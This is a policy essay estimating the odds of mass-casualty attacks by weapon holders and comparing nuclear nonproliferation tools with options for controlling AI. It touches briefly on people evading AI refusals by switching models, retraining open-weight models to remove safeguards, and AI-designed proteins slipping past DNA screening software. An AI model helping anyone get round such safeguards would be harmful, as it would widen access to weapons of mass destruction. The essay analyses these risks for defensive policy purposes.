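None of this is evidence about terrorists, because no terrorist group has ever held a nuclear weapon. With zero holder-years, we can't set an upper limit on their rate of use. We also can't use the rate for states instead, because fear of retaliation restrains many groups much less than states. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin about a year after its chemists first made it. One sect is far too few to estimate a rate, but a single holder with an even chance of using its weapon in a given year adds as much risk as nearly 700 states that each have a 0.1 per cent chance.

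### Easy nukes

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, he would have to tell them why, and that would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder about the reason and some would work it out. Confiscating all the glass would take years. Meanwhile, people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

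This is Bostrom's main illustration of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

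The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He infers this from the variety of human character and gives no count.

His one in a million is a share of people, whereas p is a yearly rate. If one person in a million would always use the weapon and everyone else never would, 10,000 holders picked at random would have a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, however long they kept it. If instead each holder had a one-in-a-million chance of using it each year, the chance that at least one of them would use it would reach 10 per cent after ten years. The real chance is probably in between, since people change and new holders replace old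 ones.

The harm done by each use also matters. Bostrom imagines a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably survive even then. If the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. The formula gives the same odds of use in both cases because it leaves out the number of deaths.

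Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from very destructive future inventions by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether the next such invention would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers only about a third of one factor of ten. This reasoning holds for inventions nobody has seen yet, but for a known weapon with few holders, halving the number of willing users would still roughly halve the risk.

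Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a blog post replying to him, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage. He has seen no data showing this trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. His doubt has some support from the history of terrorism, since no other attack has killed as many people as those of September 2001. But Bostrom's argument is about a sudden discovery. If scientists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons in 1933, no data from 1932 would have given warning of it. Hanson also fears that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, which is a serious worry when the remedy Bostrom considers is near-universal surveillance.

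### Ability and motive

Bostrom's argument is strongest if holders are much like people in general. If Amodei is right that ability and destructive motive seldom go together, the people now able to cause a plague are less likely than the average person to want to. But Amodei first says the correlation "may" be negative, then a few paragraphs later says AI "will break" it, without having established that it exists.

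Amodei gives cases instead of data: Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while carrying out bombings; the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins; and Aum Shinrikyo. He says such people become famous because they are so unusual. That may be right, but one could also cite the same cases as proof that skilled people sometimes want to kill.

Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but replies that anyone who succeeds at a hard attack must be capable, even if capable people seldom want to attack. This explains difficult attacks such as Aum's well, but not why educated people also join groups that mostly use guns and simple bombs. The negative correlation between ability and the desire to attack may therefore be weaker than he supposes.

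His conclusion holds even if the correlation is weak, however. Suppose 10,000 experts could each start a plague, with a p of one in ten million per year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 1 per cent. If AI then gave the same ability to a million more people, the chance would rise to about 64 per cent if they were no more willing than the experts, and an attack would be nearly certain if they were ten times as willing. Most of the increase comes from the number of new holders. The correlation matters more when AI adds fewer people. With 10,000 newcomers, the chance would be 2 per cent if they were as willing as the experts and about 10 per cent if they were ten times as willing.

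The weaker part of the argument is the figure of a million holders. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but a chatbot user counts as a holder of a biological weapon only if the chatbot gives him enough help to obtain one. 80,000 Hours expects AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction to stay mostly with large companies and governments, which would keep the number of holders small. It allows for exceptions through stolen models, open weights and users who get past safeguards. In hacking, where open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, people who gain access in these ways could soon outnumber the companies and governments. In biology, a model's abilities can spread just as fast without creating nearly as many holders.

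### Changing one number at a time

The formula can also represent the objections to Amodei's argument. Suppose that a million people have a model that can guide them through an attack, and that p is now each person's yearly chance of starting one, again one in a million. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years. Each row changes only what it describes, and most of the values are illustrations, not estimates.

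| Assumption | Chance of a successful attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| Every attack that someone starts succeeds | Over 99.99% |
| Only one attacker in ten persists to the end | 63% |
| Only one attempt in 20 succeeds | 39% |
| Defenders stop half of the attempts | 99.3% |
| The previous three together | 2.5% |
| p is one in 100 million | 10% |

Amodei grants that few would-be attackers may persist, but he calls this "very flimsy protection". The September 11 hijackers prepared for a long time, and people's motives change. He also observes that mass murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, though no new technology explains the change. This is another reason to doubt that holders act independently. Suppose 10,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year. If one widely reported attack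 made every other holder ten times as likely to attack, the chance of at least one attack a year would rise from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

An attempt may fail, as Aum's germ programme did. A success rate of one in 20 is close to that of novices using AI in the laboratory trial, but the trial's tasks fall well short of an attack, so the true rate for novices may be much lower. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling a rate of one in 20 would raise the result in the table from 39 to 78 per cent.

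Defenders can use AI too, but when the expected number is ten, stopping half of the attempts hardly changes the chance of at least one success. They would have to stop 99 per cent to bring that chance down to 10 per cent, which may be possible for some kinds of hacking. Amodei expects less of defence in biology. Part of the difficulty, according to Sotos, is that unless people are vaccinated beforehand, defenders must detect an outbreak, identify the germ, then develop, make and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold, and the next germ may need a different remedy. Defence can still save many lives after an attack has begun, but the table doesn't include this benefit.

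Together, these three objections reduce the chance of a successful attack from near certainty to one in 40. Someone who accepts all of them can reasonably think a successful attack unlikely, even with a million potential attackers. But that figure holds only for the chosen p, and nobody knows p for the worst acts. Even if we very generously assume that all 180,000 scientists Sotos counted could have released a deadly plague in each of the eight years he covered, and that none did, the upper limit on p would be about two in a million a year. That is too high to rule out the rate in the table's first row.

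*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that past experience is a poor guide to catastrophes from frontier AI, because many of them have neither happened nor been imagined. It proposes that separate teams write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The proposal is modelled on an American programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a radioactive bomb went off in Atlanta. Insurers can estimate that from the buildings and workers they cover. But the exercise assumes that the attack happens, so it doesn't help to estimate p, for which the underwriters would have much less evidence.

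Uncertainty about p also changes the odds. Sotos writes that letting P, his symbol for p, vary around the same average would only shorten a civilisation's expected survival. That is right if some holders are more dangerous than others, but wrong if the uncertainty is about a rate that all holders share. Suppose there is an even chance that p is two in a million and an even chance that it is practically zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of a million holders uses the weapon within ten years is about 50 per cent rather than over 99.99 per cent. Ten years without an attack would then be very strong evidence for the lower rate, but getting that evidence would mean taking the risk.

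## Treaties, inspection, export controls and sabotage

Since 1945 governments have tried to keep the number of nuclear states low by signing treaties, inspecting one another's plants, refusing to sell equipment and occasionally attacking nuclear sites. These methods depend on things that outsiders can find, such as reactors, enrichment plants and shipments. Chips and datacentres are also fairly easy to find, but a trained model is a file, which is harder to find.

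### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity in atomic energy, beginning with uranium mines. The committee did not trust inspection alone, because a government could run a plant for civilian purposes and secretly divert some of the output. Under the proposal, only the authority could legally own an enrichment plant, so anyone who found a national one would have proof of cheating, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

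The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added the conditions that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never carried out.

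Scholars give several reasons for the failure. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues stress the Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. The order of the steps would have been a problem even between friendlier governments, because whichever side gave something up first took the greater risk. Stalin had also made his own bomb programme an urgent priority in August 1945, and he was unlikely to hand it to an authority where he expected to be outvoted.

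Some writers on AI want to revive the idea of international control. An international authority could own all the largest training datacentres, so any other datacentre of that size would be proof of cheating. But companies now use AI chips for ordinary business on an enormous scale, whereas no private industry was enriching uranium in 1946. Rival countries would also distrust a proposal from the country leading in AI, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan.

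### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, and in return they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

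The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments that did not want a bomb were the most likely to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They could correct only for motives that researchers can measure, but their finding fits Sagan's view that the treaty made it easier for other governments to reward restraint and punish cheating.

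According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. They seem right about the timing. The treaty also had a simpler advantage, because a nuclear test is a clear event. Negotiators could draw a line at 1967 and know which states were on each side of it. AI capabilities increase by degrees, so any line would soon be out of date.

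The other half of the nuclear bargain, sharing the technology's benefits, may be easier to copy. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which a partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium. Hosting an AI model is roughly similar, because a country can get the benefits while the supplier keeps the weights. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has proposed a broader deal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier models, share the benefits widely and restrict other countries' access to chips. However, such an offer is less attractive when a country can download a nearly equivalent open-weight model for free.

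### What inspectors missed in Iraq, and what changed

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but it had practically no right to look anywhere else. Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear weapons programme in other buildings at the site that inspectors visited. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council let inspectors go wherever they wanted. That June, a team photographed lorries taking uranium enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

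In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have brought into force. These states declare much more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples that can reveal hidden nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which began applying it in 2016, stopped in 2021.

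Even good inspectors may not persuade a government that has made up its mind. In early 2003, inspectors in Iraq reported finding no sign that the country had revived its nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and Britain still invaded.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, but began expanding its own germ weapons programme at about the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

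In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The purpose of a biological plant is harder to prove than that of a nuclear one, because the equipment that grows germs for a weapon also grows them for vaccines. But when American and British experts visited four sites of the Soviet programme Biopreparat in January 1991, they saw much that made no sense for civilian work, even though their hosts had cleaned up beforehand. Regular visits would probably have made the programme smaller or more awkward to run. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement until the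 United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon expects arms control to be difficult for AI for the same reason as for biology, which is that neither computers nor laboratories are housed in large, distinctive buildings.

Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could still borrow from the rules for biology, for instance by sorting AI laboratories into tiers of concern and having different agencies authorise them and shut them down. This might work well inside a country that wants to enforce it, but the Soviet record is a reason not to rely on it between rivals.

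### What an inspector could count

O'Hanlon's point applies more to running a model than to training one. The largest training datacentres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see them. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so an inspectorate could in principle register each chip as it leaves the factory and later check where it is.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check what they are being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, and that their owner keep a record of how the training was done. An inspector would read the snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the declared training would have produced them. A large enough sample would very probably reveal a big secret training run. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and developers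 would worry that inspectors might steal their weights or methods.

Any limit based on the number of chips would also have to keep falling, because later developers can match a leader's earlier performance with much less computation, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. A limit that covered only the biggest developers in its first year would need to cover many smaller companies and universities a few years later.

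Inspectors could not count the copies of a model's weights. Kimi K3's weights would fit on one pocket-sized drive, and finding one such drive would not show how many others existed. The IAEA can compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves, and investigate if some is missing. A similar check would not detect copied weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

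### Export controls, from centrifuges to chips

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries began meeting the next year to agree on common rules. Their organisation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members and keeps lists of equipment and materials that members sell only under conditions such as inspection. In 1992 it added goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, because Iraq had bought much of the machinery for its nuclear programme from Western companies.

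Determined buyers got round export controls by going through places with weaker ones. Khan's network ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from a Malaysian factory and shipped them through Dubai. But this took years and left evidence, and Western governments intercepted one of the cargoes in October 2003, two months before Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

American controls on AI chips followed a similar course much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first broad restrictions on advanced chips for China to 7 October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world through the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, an unusual attempt to treat a file as a strategic material.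 The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the US government began allowing licensed chip sales to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to users in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out forbidden users.

Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could rent computing power from datacentres in South-East Asia instead of importing the chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Export controls on uranium never had this problem, because uranium cannot be enriched remotely.

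Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). By comparison, DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed. Linked datacentres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

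The exporter has to find out who the datacentre's customers are, and a refusal to disclose them counts as a warning sign. Datacentres that already supply Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. It formally rescinds the January 2025 rule, including the controls on model weights.

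The chip controls have slowed Chinese developers, most clearly when DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips. But many restricted chips have reached China anyway. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the ban failed to keep the best hardware from the companies it was aimed at. American policy is also inconsistent, since it aims to keep China short of computing power but lets it buy half as many of one chip as American customers do.

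Like the controls on centrifuges, these rules are best at delaying states, but they hardly affect terrorists. An armed group could rent about 20 H100s, which have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3. That number is far below any limit in the new rule.

### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on physical inputs can still work after the knowledge has spread. European governments restricted dynamite when any anarchist could already read how to use it. For biological weapons, the most discussed such control is on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. The companies check who each customer is and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. If it matches, they question the customer or refuse the order.

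Supplier screening keeps some value however good AI models become, because a chatbot's advice does not get an attacker past a company that refuses to sell to him. O'Hanlon lists screening among the few promising ideas for controlling biology.

Screening works only if nearly every company does it well. A group of large suppliers has screened voluntarily since 2009, but others don't, and screening costs money. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the orders. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but a careful supplier should have stopped the orders. A 2024 American policy required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

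AI also makes screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and updated versions caught most of the altered designs. Defenders are better placed here than with open weights, because a company that improves its screening can apply the improvement to every later order.

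### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel's government said the reactor would have given Saddam Hussein plutonium for nuclear weapons. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons ten years later.

Drawing on Iraqi accounts of the programme, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid did more harm than good. In her view, Iraq was drifting towards a weapons option before 1981 but had no dedicated programme, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak. The attack persuaded Saddam to fund a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. Inspectors did not discover this programme until 1991.

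Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway and that Israel gained ten years. Both sides rely on a guess about what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. But the raid did make Iraq's program harder to monitor, because Iraq replaced a plant that foreigners could watch with work they could not see. Attacks do not always have this effect. Syria never rebuilt the secret reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

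In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet malware, probably built by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. American officials later claimed that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years. Outside specialists were more doubtful, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The operation killed nobody and started no war. The malware lost most of its usefulness once security companies found it in 2010.

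Israel and the United States then attacked openly. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft struck three sites on 22 June. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer say where it kept about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

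The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The attacks badly damaged Iran's buildings and machines, but they left inspectors knowing less about the most important nuclear material. They also had not settled whether Iran would get a nuclear weapon. In November Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that both their countries wanted to prevent that, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

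### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with a large lead in AI could dominate all the others or lose control of its own system. Rivals would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival and stop the project before it succeeded, so a government that expects this has less reason to seek such a lead.

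Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs. If that failed, they could attack the datacentres' power supply, and finally the datacentres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already have enough of these abilities for MAIM to describe the present situation. To make it safer, they recommend that governments agree on how such a conflict might escalate, build datacentres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

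MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the state has to know how close the rival is. Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on this knowledge, because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell when an attack has happened. In a 2025 critique, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could know how close its rival is. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a well-defended project, and warn that a strike on datacentres might start a war.

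Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that AI companies are easy to spy on and that deterrence has always worked with somewhat vague limits. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because an unrestrained race could end in a much more dangerous attack and a treaty would need trust that does not exist. The point about spying is fairly strong at present, since RAND found that AI developers were poorly defended. But relying on spying conflicts with protecting weights from theft, because better security would also make it harder for a rival to see whether it needed to attack.

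The nuclear record offers little support for sabotage between great powers, because all the examples so far involve a stronger state attacking a weaker one. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, and asked whether Moscow might cooperate, but they let China test its bomb. Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict this, since strong states are hard to attack without starting a major war. The United States and China are both much stronger now than China was then.

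A strike on a datacentre might also destroy only the hardware, because a state that fears an attack will keep backups of the model's weights elsewhere. It may also spread its training over hidden sites, as Iraq did with enrichment after Osirak. A training run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place would be difficult to hide, so the threat of a strike is most credible against the largest projects.

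An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre for security research, warns that governments may increasingly mistake failures of AI systems for hostile acts. Long training runs often break down for ordinary reasons, and under MAIM a developer would have to ask each time whether a foreign power was responsible. Baum and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, take nearly the opposite approach to MAIM. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A government would have trouble adopting both policies, because MAIM tries to keep the peace through the kind of sabotage that the other policy is meant to deter.

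None of this would deter terrorists, who have no datacentres to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address terrorism separately and propose controlling chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

### The United States, China and terrorists

Rivals have cooperated against nuclear terrorism before. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a weapon. After the Soviet collapse, it paid to guard and dismantle much of the arsenal, and in 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee, out of reach of thieves in Kazakhstan. A government cannot remove a published AI model from circulation in this way, so cooperation on AI has to focus on what happens before release and on those trying to misuse the models.

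The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it produced nothing of substance. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi went further and agreed to set up a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a regular dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

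The agreement soon proved narrow. Washington announced its new chip rule on 16 November, just as Trump was leaving for Asia to see Xi (The Standard's *US to curb China's access to AI chips*). In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). After the trip, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than the Lima statement but very loose, because even approving a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would count as taking part.

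The essays Brookings published come from its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University and focus on terrorists and criminals. Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency lines of communication.

Boko Haram's members got around refusals partly by switching models, and shared guidelines would make switching less useful. But Chan's guidelines cover how developers deploy models and what the models may say, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to say what the guidelines forbid. To cover open-weight models, the two governments would have to agree on tests that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so Beijing would give up more.

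American and Chinese AI companies would find it hard to share information about dangerous users. Examples of misuse would help Chinese companies recognise the same people, but they would also show how American companies detect misuse, and Anthropic says that Chinese state hackers are among those it has caught. The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, and China objected strongly. Sharing would work best for groups that both countries fear, such as the Islamic State.

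Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, recommends starting with small exchanges on particular dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. He also warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Another, Zheng Lefeng, argues that an agreement between two countries cannot be enough, because attackers will look for the system with the weakest rules. He wants the United Nations to take up the issue. Speakers at the UN called for international controls on AI in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump's position in Shenzhen makes such controls unlikely.

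Chan's emergency line is the proposal closest to what the governments have agreed. He imagines a group attacking one country and making the attack appear to come from the other. A quick call could then prevent retaliation against the wrong state, provided that the call was answered and each side believed the other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
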